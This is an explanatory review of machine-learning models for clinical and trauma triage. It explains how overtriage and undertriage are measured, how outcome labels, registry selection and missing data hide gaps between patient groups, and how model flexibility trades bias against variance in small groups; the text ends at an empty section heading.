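# Group bias, model complexity and accuracy in machine-learning models for clinical triage

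## Triage, mistriage and bias between patient groups

Clinical triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care and how specialised that care must be. Ambulance crews and nurses do it within minutes, using a few observations and usually a checklist. Researchers also fit statistical and machine-learning models to the records of past patients. These models use a patient's age, vital signs and visible injuries to estimate the chance that the patient is severely ill or injured. Some are simple enough to work out on paper, while others combine hundreds of decision rules to try to identify patients whom simpler tools miss.

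A more complex model can find more of the severely injured overall while missing more of them in one group of patients. In an invented example, 1,000 patients are severely injured, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one. A simple model finds 80% of the severe cases in the large group and 70% in the small one, or 79% overall. A complex model finds 86% and 60%, or 83.4% overall, but misses ten more patients in the small group than the simple model did. The difference between two groups in a measure like this is called a group gap, and here it grows from 10 to 26 percentage points.

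### Three triage decisions

Field triage determines which hospital an injured person is taken to. Newgard, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients*, describe the task as picking out the seriously injured from the much larger number whom an ordinary hospital can treat. Seriously injured people do better in trauma centres, which keep surgeons and equipment ready for severe injuries. In an American study that the guideline cites, seriously injured adults had 20% lower in-hospital mortality in top-level trauma centres than in other hospitals.

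Trauma team activation determines who is waiting when the patient arrives. *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center* (Davis, Dirks and colleagues, 2017) describes a Californian trauma centre where a full activation brings a senior trauma surgeon within 15 minutes and a limited activation brings surgeons in training within 30 minutes.

Emergency-department triage determines which ill or injured patients can wait. In more than 70% of American emergency departments, a nurse rates each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, from I (most critical) to V. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments*, compared the assigned levels with the care patients later needed in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals. They judged the level wrong in 32% of visits. Triage with the index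 identified 66% of critically ill patients. Black patients made up 15.1% of all visits but 18.2% of those rated less urgent than they were, so mistriage differed between groups even without a machine-learning model.

Trauma studies also need a rule for who counts as severely injured. Most use the Injury Severity Score, which hospital staff calculate afterwards by grading the worst injury in each body region, squaring the three highest grades and adding the squares. A score of 16 or more usually means major trauma, and a single grade-4 injury is enough to reach it. A crew or a model has to predict the score because it isn't known at the roadside.

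### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means sending a patient who needs urgent or specialised care to a lower level of care, which delays treatment and can be fatal. Overtriage means giving high-level care to a patient who does not need it. Its harms are more diffuse. *Major Trauma Triage Tool Study (MATTS) expert consensus-derived injury assessment tool* (Fuller, Howes and colleagues, 2024) lists delays in emergency departments, ambulances tied up on longer journeys, and patients separated from their families for no benefit.

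Both rates come from a two-by-two table. This one holds the counts from Davis and colleagues' hospital for 2013 to 2015.

| | Severe (score 16 or more) | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team activation | a = 1,026 | b = 848 | 1,874 |
| No full activation | c = 1,256 | d = 3,901 | 5,157 |
| Total | 2,282 | 4,749 | 7,031 |

Sensitivity is the share of severe cases that triage flags, a/(a + c), here 45%. The undertriage rate is the remainder, c/(a + c), or 55%. For overtriage there are two formulas in common use:

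- **1 minus specificity**, also called the false positive rate: b/(b + d), the share of non-severe patients whom triage flags. Here it is 18%.
- **1 minus positive predictive value**: b/(a + b), the share of flagged patients who turn out not to be severe. Here it is 45%.

The same hospital, with the same patients and decisions, therefore has an overtriage rate of either 18% or 45%. The difference matters because an official target lies between the two rates.

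The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) set the targets that most trauma research still uses, which are undertriage of at most 5% and overtriage of 25 to 35%. The manual calculates overtriage as a percentage of all patients sent to the trauma centre (1 minus positive predictive value). Newgard and colleagues give the same 35% ceiling but describe overtriage as a percentage of patients with minor to moderate injuries (1 minus specificity). The Californian hospital misses the target by 10 points under the College's formula but meets it comfortably under Newgard and colleagues' wording.

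The College's manual also offers a variant of undertriage for team activation, the "matrix method", which divides the missed severe cases by all patients who had no full activation, c/(c + d). This method lowers the hospital's undertriage rate from 55% to 24%. Davis and colleagues doubted that either number measured harm. Mortality was 4% among the severe cases without full activation and 32% among those with it, which suggests that the activation criteria identified the patients in most danger and that the injury score was a poor guide to who needed the full team.

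Davis and colleagues found no study that had validated the targets, and they cite an estimate that Pennsylvania's trauma centres would need five times their capacity to reduce undertriage to 5%. A systematic review cited by Newgard and colleagues found undertriage of 14 to 34% in field triage. The College has since replaced the manual for most centres. Its *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires centres to review their over- and undertriage rates, and in its *VRC 2022 Standards Q&As* the College tells centres to use only the new standards. Researchers still measure models against the 5% and 35% targets.

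### Why the two overtriage rates drift apart

One practical reason hospitals prefer the second formula is that counting every patient with only minor injuries as a correct decision would make almost any protocol look precise. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol in a Norwegian trauma centre* reports that the hospital treated about 3,400 such patients a year, hardly any of whom would have been considered for a trauma team. People who build models tend to prefer the false positive rate because they can read it directly from the curve they use to compare models.

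The distance between the two depends on how common severe injury is. Write *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for the share of patients who are severe. Then

positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit of the Swedish On Scene Injury Severity Prediction*, Bakidou, Caragounis and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 47,357 Swedish patients and tested it on 29,709 Norwegian patients, of whom 25.2% were severely injured. At a false positive rate of 35%, the model identified 83% of the severe cases, with a positive predictive value of 0.45. Its overtriage therefore meets the 35% target if measured as the false positive rate, but is 55% by the formula in the College's manual, which is one minus the positive predictive value.

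Overtriage by the College's formula also depends on how common severe injury is. According to *The accuracy of prehospital triage decisions in English trauma networks*, about 3.1% of acutely injured ambulance patients in England have major trauma. If the model kept its sensitivity and false positive rate in that population, its positive predictive value would fall to about 0.07, and overtriage by the College's formula would be 93%. The same applies within one hospital. If severe injury is rarer in one patient group than in another, 1 minus positive predictive value will be higher for that group, even if the model has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both.

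Studies also differ in which triage decision they assess, as well as in the formula they use. In the Norwegian registry, with severe injury defined as a score above 15, Bakidou and colleagues calculated undertriage of 53.3% and overtriage of 31.6% for the choice of hospital, and 15.5% and 85.4% for team activation. The results differ partly because the two calculations use different overtriage formulas and partly because the decisions are different. An overtriage figure is nearly useless for comparison unless both its formula and the decision it refers to are known.

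### From checklist to neural network

Most trauma triage tools are checklists. In *'Endless variation on a theme'*, Fuller, Holt and colleagues (2024) collected 53 tools from Britain and abroad. Of these, 42 were lists of criteria drawn up by experts, ten were statistical scores and one was an electronic prediction model. A checklist typically flags a patient who meets any one of its main criteria, even if everything else looks normal.

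Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. In its basic form, the weights are the same for everybody, so a 10-point drop in blood pressure changes the score by the same amount at age 25 as at age 80. That may be wrong, since a reading that is harmless in a young adult can mean shock in an old one. The American field guideline therefore uses a higher blood-pressure cut-off, 110, for people aged 65 and over. A logistic regression can represent this age difference only if somebody adds a term that combines age with blood pressure.

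A decision tree can learn such a rule without anyone specifying it. It splits the records with one yes-or-no question after another (65 or over? blood pressure below 110?) and predicts the risk from the patients who end up in the same branch. Each additional question leaves fewer patients in each branch. A random forest grows many trees, each on a random sample of the records and with a random choice of inputs at each split, and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting builds small trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Bakidou and colleagues used XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step after each layer, which lets it approximate very complex relationships. Language models are large neural networks that work on text.

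All of these except the checklist normally produce a predicted risk, and someone must choose the threshold above which a patient is flagged. Lowering it reduces undertriage but increases false positives. Bakidou and colleagues' model had undertriage of 16.8% at the threshold that held its false positive rate to 35%. When they lowered the threshold until undertriage reached 5%, the false positive rate rose to 61%, so no threshold met both targets.

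Two further measures, the AUROC and calibration, do not depend on a particular threshold. The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random severe case above a random non-severe one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This model scored 0.83. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. The model slightly overestimated risk among the patients it rated as high-risk, fewer of whom were severely injured than it predicted.

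### What "complex" means

People call a model complex for at least three reasons. It may be flexible, meaning that the fitted function can closely fit the records, it may use many inputs, or it may be hard for a clinician to follow. A model can be complex in one of these senses without being complex in the others. Flexibility is the sense that matters for gaps between groups, so "model complexity" means flexibility from here on.

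Checklists show why the distinction is needed. The tools in Fuller, Holt and colleagues' collection use a median of 19 variables and as many as 31, while the statistical models among them use relatively few. Bakidou and colleagues' boosted trees take 21 inputs, counting each injured body region separately, so they use about as many variables as an ordinary checklist but are much more flexible. A single deep tree is also flexible, but a reader with enough time can trace any one of its predictions. The order from checklist to neural network is only a rough guide because flexibility also depends on a model's settings. For example, a boosted model with a few very shallow trees may be less flexible than a logistic regression with dozens of terms that combine variables.

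If a neural network with 50 inputs outperforms a score with five, the improvement may come from the extra inputs rather than the network's flexibility. A study can isolate the effect of flexibility only by giving both models the same inputs.

### Rare outcomes and small groups

Class imbalance means that the predicted outcome is rare in the data. How rare it is depends heavily on where the data come from. Severe cases made up 3.1% of injured ambulance patients in England but 25.2% of Bakidou and colleagues' Norwegian sample. The Norwegian share is higher because trauma registries mainly enrol people who already looked badly hurt or turned out to be.

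Group imbalance means that some patient groups have far fewer records than others. It can exist without class imbalance, and the groups need not be defined by age, sex or race. Bignami, Berdini and Bellini (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, note that data come predominantly from high-volume trauma centres, which may make a model perform worse in smaller hospitals.

The rarity of severe injury and the small size of a patient group compound each other. Among 100,000 injured ambulance patients at the English rate, there are 3,100 severe cases. A group that makes up 5% of the patients and has the same rate of severe injury accounts for 155 of them. The model has to learn anything distinctive about severe injury in that group from those 155 cases, while the other 2,945 pull the fit toward the patterns in everyone else.

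One can argue either way about whether model complexity harms small groups. On the pessimistic view, a flexible model can mistake chance variation for real patterns, and is especially likely to do so with only 155 severe cases. Its gains would then come in groups with many records.

The optimistic view is that flexible models could help small patient groups most, because different groups may need different rules. *Group Probability-Weighted Tree Sums* (2022) gives the example of infants, who cannot give the spoken responses that are highly predictive in adults. A rigid model fitted to all patients will mostly learn the majority's rule and apply it to everyone. Fitting a separate model to each group avoids this but ignores what the groups have in common. A flexible model might learn both the shared pattern and the exceptions.

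Alternatively, model complexity may hardly matter. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* (2021) found no benefit from replacing logistic regression with boosted trees in simulations with 813,567 American and 30,577 Swedish patients. If a flexible model and a rigid one make nearly the same predictions, their gaps between patient groups will also be nearly the same. But equal mistriage totals do not guarantee similar gaps, because two models can miss the same number of patients and still miss different people.

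Much depends on whether the signs of severe illness differ between groups and whether the smaller group has enough severe cases for a model to learn the difference. Trauma researchers have begun to examine complexity, accuracy and fairness together, as Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2023) did with 50,644 registry cases in *Group Bias and the Complexity/Accuracy Tradeoff in Machine Learning-Based Trauma Triage Models*.

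## Choosing the outcome, the data and the groups to compare

Developers train a triage model on patient records, each with a label, which is the outcome the model should predict. They choose the label before deciding how complex the model should be, and that choice can create a gap between groups that later tests will miss. Most available labels record what clinicians did, so if one group received less care than it needed, its patients look less ill in the data than they were.

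In an invented example, 100 patients in each of two groups need admission to hospital. Doctors admit 90 of them in group A and 70 in group B, and wrongly send the rest home. A model flags 80% of the admitted patients and 20% of those sent home, in both groups. Its sensitivity is 80% in both groups when measured against the hospital's records, but when measured against actual need it is 74% in group A (72 admitted patients plus 2 sent home) and 62% in group B (56 plus 6).

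If a label captures a share *m* of the patients in need, and a model flags a share *s* of the patients the label captures and a share *u* of those it misses, the model's sensitivity to need is *ms* + (1 − *m*)*u*. When *s* and *u* are the same in groups A and B, the hidden gap is (*m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub>)(*s* − *u*). A model that fits the label more closely has a higher *s*. If *u* does not rise too, the hidden gap grows while the measured gap stays at zero.

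The direction of the error depends on the outcome.

| Outcome | What it records | How a group that gets too little care appears |
|---|---|---|
| Past triage decision | A clinician's first judgement | Less urgent than it was |
| Hospital admission | A doctor's later judgement | Less ill than it was |
| Injury Severity Score above 15 | Injuries that staff found and graded | Less injured, if it had fewer scans |
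| Emergency intervention | Treatment that staff gave | Less in need than it was |
| Death | The illness and the care together | More ill at triage than it was |

### Past triage decisions

A model trained on past triage decisions learns the clinicians' mistakes as if they were correct. *Enhancing trauma triage in low-resource settings using machine learning* (Nsubuga, Kintu and colleagues, 2025) used such decisions as labels for 4,109 trauma patients at a hospital in rural Uganda. Its models predicted the first decision about each patient, such as surgery or treatment and discharge. The best models reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.62 for the Kampala Trauma Score, an established measure based on age, vital signs and the number of serious injuries. Sex, age and the hours taken to reach hospital were the strongest predictors.

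The only other input was the mechanism of injury, so the models had no information about blood pressure or consciousness. Nsubuga and colleagues link the importance of sex to the higher rate of injury among men. That could explain why 62% of the patients were male, but not why sex helps to predict what happened next, because everyone in the data was already injured. Men may have arrived with worse injuries, or clinicians may have sent men to surgery more readily than similarly injured women. The registry held the Kampala score, so comparing men and women with the same score would have helped to separate these explanations. The study reports neither that comparison nor the models' accuracy by sex, and leaves fairness checks to future work.

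The label also has a more basic problem, which is that some of its codes are probably wrong. Of the 4,009 patients with a recorded decision, 803 have the code "N/A (Died)", but a separate field shows only 63 deaths. Only 32 patients have the code for admission to a ward. If some codes are wrong, the AUROC partly measures how well the models reproduce a recording error.

### Hospital admission

Admission is a popular label because every hospital records it. Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, studied admission in 389,835 adult visits to one Boston emergency department. They matched visits by patients from each other racial group to visits by White patients with similar complaints, vital signs, triage levels and other illnesses. The odds of admission were 0.74 times as high for Black patients as for White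 patients, 0.68 times for Hispanic patients and 0.87 times for Asian patients. With an odds ratio of 0.74, if doctors admitted 40% of White patients, they would admit about 33% of comparable Black patients.

Matching on triage level probably makes this result conservative. Black patients were also less likely to get an urgent triage level (odds ratio 0.76). If nurses rated them too low, Black patients at any given level would on average be sicker than White patients, and doctors should have admitted them more often.

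Coggan, Bischops and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients*, found the same two steps in 339,400 visits to a Boston children's emergency department. Black children had lower odds than White children of being triaged as "emergent" (odds ratio 0.70), and those who were had lower odds of admission (0.86). The researchers also trained a gradient-boosting model to predict admission, and the triage level mattered more to its predictions for Black children than for White children. Nurses' ratings can therefore influence a model even when it is trained to predict something else.

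Neither study proves that doctors wrongly sent patients home. Matching removes only the differences that a hospital records. In the children's study, full adjustment raised the odds ratio for Black children's admission from 0.44 to 0.77, and better records might have raised it further. The doctors may also have admitted too many White patients. Either way, a model trained on these admissions would learn a different standard of need for each group.

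### Injury scores, interventions and death

An injury score depends less on opinions about where a patient should go. But staff can grade only the injuries they find, and finding internal ones often takes a scan. In their study of children, Coggan and colleagues cite research in which Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American children were less likely than White children to get imaging. Those gaps were narrower for conditions with standard protocols. If gaps are also narrower in major trauma, the effect on injury scores may be small.

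Undetected injuries can also affect the inputs. *On Scene Injury Severity Prediction (OSISP) model for trauma* (Bakidou, Caragounis and colleagues, 2023) describes the development of the Swedish model that the group later tested in Norway. Nine of the model's 21 inputs are injured body regions, which the researchers took from codes that hospital staff assigned afterwards. If nobody finds a patient's chest injury, it is missing from the inputs and the score used as the label is too low, so a prediction of low risk counts as correct. When the researchers removed these nine inputs, the AUROC fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.57–0.74.

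The need for emergency intervention is closer to the purpose of triage. Sax and colleagues' measure for emergency departments combines critical treatments, such as ventilation and transfusion, with a count of the kinds of tests and treatments used. A patient assigned to level II or III who used fewer than two kinds counts as overtriaged. That rule would misclassify a patient who needed blood tests and a scan but got neither. Staff rarely withhold ventilation from someone who can't breathe, so unequal care is less likely to distort a label limited to such treatments.

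A combined outcome can also depend heavily on one treatment. Concentrated glucose, which treats low blood sugar, accounted for half of the level III visits classed as undertriaged because of a second-tier critical drug. By this measure, a group could appear more undertriaged just because more of its members have diabetes.

Death is hard to miscount, but it is rare. In the Swedish sample, 3.6% of patients died within 30 days. Whether a patient dies also depends on care after triage. A patient saved by surgery counts as low-risk even though the surgery was essential, and a group that gets worse care will have more deaths at the same severity of injury. This error runs in the opposite direction to the others. Testing a model against both death and a treatment-based outcome is therefore useful, because a gap between groups that appears under both is harder to attribute to the label.

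### How evenly nurses triage

Sax and colleagues also compared groups after adjusting for vital signs, medical history and hospital. Relative to correct triage, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage than White patients. The higher risk of both errors suggests that triage levels matched Black patients' needs less reliably, as well as being too low more often. Hispanic and White patients had almost the same risks. The overall undertriage rate varied threefold between the 21 hospitals.

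An experiment can test whether nurses treat identical patients differently, which records can't fully show. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which 191 nurses watched filmed cases. White, Black and Hispanic actors played each case, and the researchers randomly chose which version a nurse saw. Nurses undertriaged 18% of the White actors' cases, 22% of the Black actors' and 24% of the Hispanic actors'. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic actors as for White actors (95% confidence interval 1.002 to 2.82) and 1.53 times as high for Black actors as for White actors (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 2.56).

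This suggests bias, but the evidence is not strong. Only 24% of the invited nurses responded, and the lower end of the interval for the Hispanic group only just excludes no difference. Each group also had only one actor per case, so some of the difference could come from the acting.

Undertriage can also differ more by language than by race. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* covers 74,564 visits for behavioural health. Nurses undertriaged 8.1% of visits by Hispanic patients, 8.3% by Black patients and 8.5% by White patients. The rate was 10.4% for patients who preferred Spanish and 8.3% for those who preferred English. In Sax and colleagues' study of adults, however, patients whose main language was not English had a slightly lower risk of undertriage. Because these results differ, a developer has to measure disparities in each hospital's training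 data rather than assume they match those found elsewhere.

### Who gets into a trauma registry

Trauma registries pose another problem, because entry can depend on a past triage decision. The Swedish Trauma Registry includes every patient for whom a hospital activated a trauma alert, and hospitalised patients with a New Injury Severity Score above 15 even without an alert. (This score adds the squares of the severity scores for the three worst injuries, wherever they are in the body.) Patients with lesser injuries therefore enter only if someone judged them serious enough for an alert.

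Suppose two groups each have 50 severely injured patients and 1,000 others. All the severe cases enter the registry, but the others enter only if staff raise an alert, which they do for 20% of them in the first group and 10% in the second. The registry then contains 50 severe cases among 250 patients in the first group (20%) and 50 among 150 in the second (33%). The true share is just under 5% in both. A model trained on this registry will overestimate risk for everyone. If its inputs let it tell the groups apart, it will overestimate more for the group that got fewer alerts.

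This error can partly cancel the error from a label that understates a group's needs. Researchers cannot measure how much it does so using the registry alone, because the registry is missing the patients whose data they would need.

The registry used in the 2023 paper by Bakidou and colleagues leaves out patients whom doctors declare dead on arrival. In 2020 it covered about 63% of the trauma patients who needed intensive care, and coverage differed between regions. The researchers then excluded children under 15, transfers between hospitals and patients who had not come by ambulance, among others. These exclusions cut the data from 75,602 registrations to 47,357 and removed half of the severe cases but only a third of the rest. Excluding transfers may also remove some patients whom crews first took to the wrong hospital, which are the cases most needed to train a field-triage model.

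### Missing data

Dropping patients with incomplete records can distort the data further. When Bakidou and colleagues did this in one version of their dataset, the sample shrank by 38%, but the number of patients in cardiac arrest fell by 85%, from 360 to 55. Crews may have no time to record a breathing rate during a resuscitation. The shares of women and of people over 55 barely changed. The researchers also tried keeping patients with incomplete records, either by treating "missing" as its own category or by estimating the missing values from the rest of the record.

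Missing medical histories are harder to handle because the record doesn't show that anything is missing. If a patient's list of conditions does not include heart failure, the patient may not have it or may have it undiagnosed, and the model's input is zero in both cases.

Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023) measured part of the effect in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*. They used a version of TriageGO, a tool that recommends triage levels in several American emergency departments. It consists of three random forests, which predict hospital admission, an emergency procedure, and death or intensive care. The researchers trained it on records from 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital. They made predictions for the test patients twice, once with the conditions listed at triage and once with the fuller list from the end of the visit.

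For admission, the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.83 for Black patients and from 0.74 to 0.80 for White patients, so both groups gained about equally. The results for missed admissions were slightly different.

| Admission model | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Missed admissions, list at triage | 41.7% | 38.5% |
| Missed admissions, fuller list | 27.3% | 22.6% |
| False positive rate, list at triage | 19.9% | 26.4% |
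| False positive rate, fuller list | 22.6% | 31.6% |

Fuller histories reduced missed admissions in both groups, but the gap between the groups widened from 3.1 to 4.7 percentage points. That change could be due to chance, but it may also reflect who got a fuller history. At triage, about 36% of visits in each group had no conditions listed. By the end, that share had fallen to 24% for Black patients and 20% for White patients.

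Black patients were more likely to leave before anyone saw them and more likely to go home from the emergency department, so staff had fewer chances to add a diagnosis to their end-of-visit list. The list is therefore an imperfect record of patients' conditions. The study can measure the effect of conditions that staff recorded late, but not of conditions that nobody recorded, which could matter more.

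### Two claims about avoiding bias

Bakidou and colleagues (2023) note that socioeconomic status, ethnicity, age and gender affect the care that injured people receive. They argue that the training process deals with such factors, which "will not influence the prediction during the patient assessment". As written, this is wrong for age and gender, which are inputs to the model. Ethnicity and socioeconomic status are not inputs, but they could still affect predictions through the mechanism of injury, the selection of patients or the injuries that staff found. The paper gives no results by group that would show whether they do.

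The label is an injury score, so the model doesn't directly copy ambulance crews' choices of hospital. Past judgements still have some influence, because a less injured patient is in the training data only if somebody raised an alert. This is becoming a practical question, as the project has tested a tablet prototype with ambulance teams, according to *Towards Intelligent Clinical Decision Support Systems for Prehospital Trauma Triage* (Bakidou, 2025).

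The second claim, that leaving out race removes bias, is partly true. In the earlier example, doctors admitted 40% of White patients and 33% of comparable Black patients. If three-quarters of the patients are White, a model that cannot tell the groups apart will predict about 38% for everyone, which removes the difference between the two groups' predictions. But if other inputs, such as home address or recorded history, differ by race, the model can partly reconstruct the lower rate for Black patients. Leaving out race also doesn't fill in diagnoses that are missing from the data because nobody made them.

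The Johns Hopkins results directly test whether omitting race removes bias, since race is not an input to TriageGO. The model still missed more of the Black patients' admissions and wrongly flagged more of the White patients. In *When Relying on Historical Data, Do Not Apply Bias from Past Decisions* (Brooks, 2024), Jeremiah Hinson, a co-author of the study, said that omitting race may not completely remove bias and that the tool's predictions were "equally accurate" across groups in the hospital system. Whether they were depends on the measure, since the AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients but sensitivity to admission was about three points lower.

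Those error rates alone don't prove that the model is unfair. The White patients were older and went home less often, and a single threshold usually produces different error rates in groups with different levels of risk. But the researchers could only see the gap because they had kept race in the test records, and a developer who deletes race from the data entirely can't check for one.

### Choosing the groups

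A sensible starting point is to compare groups that may have had unequal care and groups in which severe illness looks different. Age matters for both reasons, but which age group is at risk depends on the triage decision. In Sax and colleagues' emergency departments, patients aged 80 and over had a third lower risk of undertriage than those under 30. In trauma, Bakidou and colleagues cite research showing that older people with severe injuries are more likely to be undertriaged. Their model divides age only at 55, so a 56-year-old and a 90-year-old have the same value. Results should be reported in narrower age bands, even if the model doesn't use them.

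Sex and mechanism of injury need to be examined together. In the Ugandan data, falls caused 40% of women's injuries and road accidents 30%, while road accidents caused 38% of men's. If a model is worse at recognising severe injuries from falls, it will tend to miss more women, even if it works equally well for men and women who have fallen. The remedy would then be better information about falls rather than adjusting predictions by sex.

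Broad categories can hide large differences. In the children's study by Coggan and colleagues, doctors admitted 11.2% of patients whose main language was Spanish and 22.7% of those whose main language was Arabic. The combined rate for all patients whose main language was not English was about 14%, which describes neither group well. These rates are unadjusted, so they don't show unequal treatment, but a model's errors could differ just as much within the combined group.

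Racial categories have the same weakness. Coggan and colleagues' adult study has one "Asian" category for 17,323 visits, and Sax and colleagues put American Indian, Native Hawaiian and multiracial patients together with those whose race was unknown. Teeple and colleagues point out that hospital records mix race reported by patients with race assigned by staff, so the categories also depend on who filled in the form. In the children's study, race was unknown for 11% of visits, which is too many to drop without checking how the model performs for them.

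Gaps between intersectional groups can be larger than the gaps for any single attribute. Sax and colleagues found that Black men had a 41% higher risk of undertriage than White women, while Black patients overall had an 18.5% higher risk than White patients. Multiplying the separate effects of race and sex gives about 46%, so neither effect amplified the other. But the combined gap is more than twice the gap for race alone, and a table that reports race and sex separately would not show it.

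Finer groups soon have too few patients for precise estimates. The adult study had 949 visits by American Indian patients, and it estimated their odds of admission relative to White patients at between 0.88 and 1.3, which is compatible with a disparity in either direction. Developers can still record the finest categories available and combine them only when reporting results. They should also name the main comparisons before looking at any model's errors, because among dozens of possible groups some will show a gap by chance.

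## How added complexity can widen or narrow the gaps

With a sound label and well-chosen groups, a developer still has to decide how flexible the model should be. A more flexible model can help a small group whose signs of severe injury differ from the majority's, but it can also harm that group by fitting chance patterns in its few records. Most of the evidence on which effect is larger comes from theory and experiments outside medicine.

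### Model bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separated the two effects with a thought experiment. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same population and fitting a model to each. For any one patient, the majority vote of these models is the typical prediction. There is also a best possible prediction, which makes full use of the inputs. The average error in a group then has three parts:

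- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible prediction makes, because patients with identical inputs can have different outcomes.
- **Model bias** is the error that arises when the typical prediction differs from the best possible one. This is a statistical term and has nothing to do with prejudice.
- **Variance** is the error that arises when individual models differ from the typical one because of the particular records in their training sets.

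With *N*, *B* and *V* for the three parts, the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

|(*N*<sub>0</sub> − *N*<sub>1</sub>) + (*B*<sub>0</sub> − *B*<sub>1</sub>) + (*V*<sub>0</sub> − *V*<sub>1</sub>)|.

The formula applies to the undertriage rate and the false positive rate as well as to total error. For yes-or-no predictions, variance can even reduce error, because when the typical prediction for a patient is wrong, a model that departs from it is right.

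Added complexity usually lowers model bias but raises variance, and it cannot remove noise. More records can reduce variance, and more informative inputs can reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, a model can close the gap on average only by using new information or by predicting less accurately than it could.

In practice, variance, noise and model bias are hard to tell apart. Developers can estimate variance by refitting a model to random resamples of the data. But as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, they often cannot estimate noise or model bias directly, because nobody knows the best possible prediction. Comparing two models on the same patients is easier because, as Chen and colleagues note, the noise cancels out. The cancellation is exact for squared error but only approximate for yes-or-no predictions, where their formula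 weights the noise by how often a model agrees with the best prediction.

Their own experiments show how much of a gap can come from variance. They trained random forests on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The share of high earners the models missed differed between men and women, and this gap fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. By extrapolating this trend, they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

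Small groups do not always have the highest error. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Predictions for a small group still tend to be less stable. In a test on photographs of faces, *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) found that equally good models gave conflicting predictions more often for people from the under-represented racial group.

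### One blood-pressure cut-off or two

An invented example shows how model bias and variance trade off. Older patients make up 10% of the data, and 5% of the patients in each age group are severely injured. Younger patients are severely injured exactly when their systolic blood pressure is below 90, and older patients exactly when it is below 110. Half of the severely injured older patients and a tenth of the younger patients who are not severely injured have pressures between 90 and 110.

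A model with a single cut-off will put it at about 90, where it finds the severe cases among younger patients but misses half of those among older patients. Raising the cut-off to 110 would find 2.5 more severe cases per 1,000 patients, but it would also wrongly flag about 86 younger patients. That is worthwhile only if one missed case counts for more than 34 false alarms. Model bias causes the misses among older patients, and adding records of the same kind would not reduce them.

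A model that splits on age can have two cut-offs, one for each age group. Suppose each cut-off is the highest pressure among that group's severe cases in the training data. If there are *k* such cases, the model misses on average 1/(*k* + 1) of new severe cases in that group, because a new patient is as likely as each of the other *k* to have the highest pressure and so fall above the cut-off.

| | 1,000 patients | 50,000 patients |
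|---|---|---|
| Severe cases in the data, younger and older | 45 and 5 | 2,250 and 250 |
| Older severe cases missed, one cut-off | about 50% | about 50% |
| Older severe cases missed, two cut-offs | 17% on average | 0.4% on average |
| Younger severe cases missed, two cut-offs | 2% on average | 0.04% on average |

The second cut-off helps older patients even when it is based on five cases, but how much it helps depends partly on chance. About one in six training sets of that size would produce a cut-off that misses more than 30% of severe cases among older patients, and one in 32 would miss more than half. With 250 cases, miss rates this high almost never occur.

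Now suppose that severe injury shows as a pressure below 90 in patients of all ages. With 1,000 patients, a model with one cut-off sets it using all 50 severe cases and misses about 2% of severe cases in each age group. The model with two cut-offs still misses 17% of severe cases among older patients, because it sets their cut-off using only five cases. The added complexity therefore creates a gap of more than 14 percentage points between the age groups. With 50,000 patients, it creates a gap of less than half a point.

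A separate cut-off for the small group does better on average than a single one once the group has more than 1/*b* − 1 severe cases in the training data, where *b* is the share of the group's severe cases that the single cut-off misses. If the single cut-off misses 10% of them, the group needs more than nine severe cases, which means more than 1,800 patients in the whole dataset. If it misses 2%, the group needs more than 49, or more than 9,800 patients in the whole dataset. A separate cut-off is therefore worth using even in a small dataset if the groups differ greatly, but it needs far more data if the difference is subtle.

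In real data, the blood pressures of severely injured patients overlap with those of other patients. Some severely injured patients keep a normal pressure, and no cut-off will identify them. If this happens more often in older patients, the resulting gap between age groups will persist until the model has another input. Overlap also makes flexible models riskier. A deep tree can create a branch for one severely injured older patient with an unusual reading, and then flag others who resemble that patient in irrelevant ways.

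Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, derived a formula for a similar case, in which each group has its own cut-off and the labels are noisy. They measure error by how far the learned cut-off lies from the true one. The expected gap is

√(2/π) × (σ<sub>0</sub>/√*n*<sub>0</sub> − σ<sub>1</sub>/√*n*<sub>1</sub>),

where *n* is a group's number of records and σ the amount of noise in its labels. If the noise is equal and one group has nine times as many records as the other, the smaller group's error is three times as large. If a group's labels are twice as noisy, it needs four times as many records to reach the same error. Equal representation therefore does not guarantee equal error.

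### What simple rules leave out

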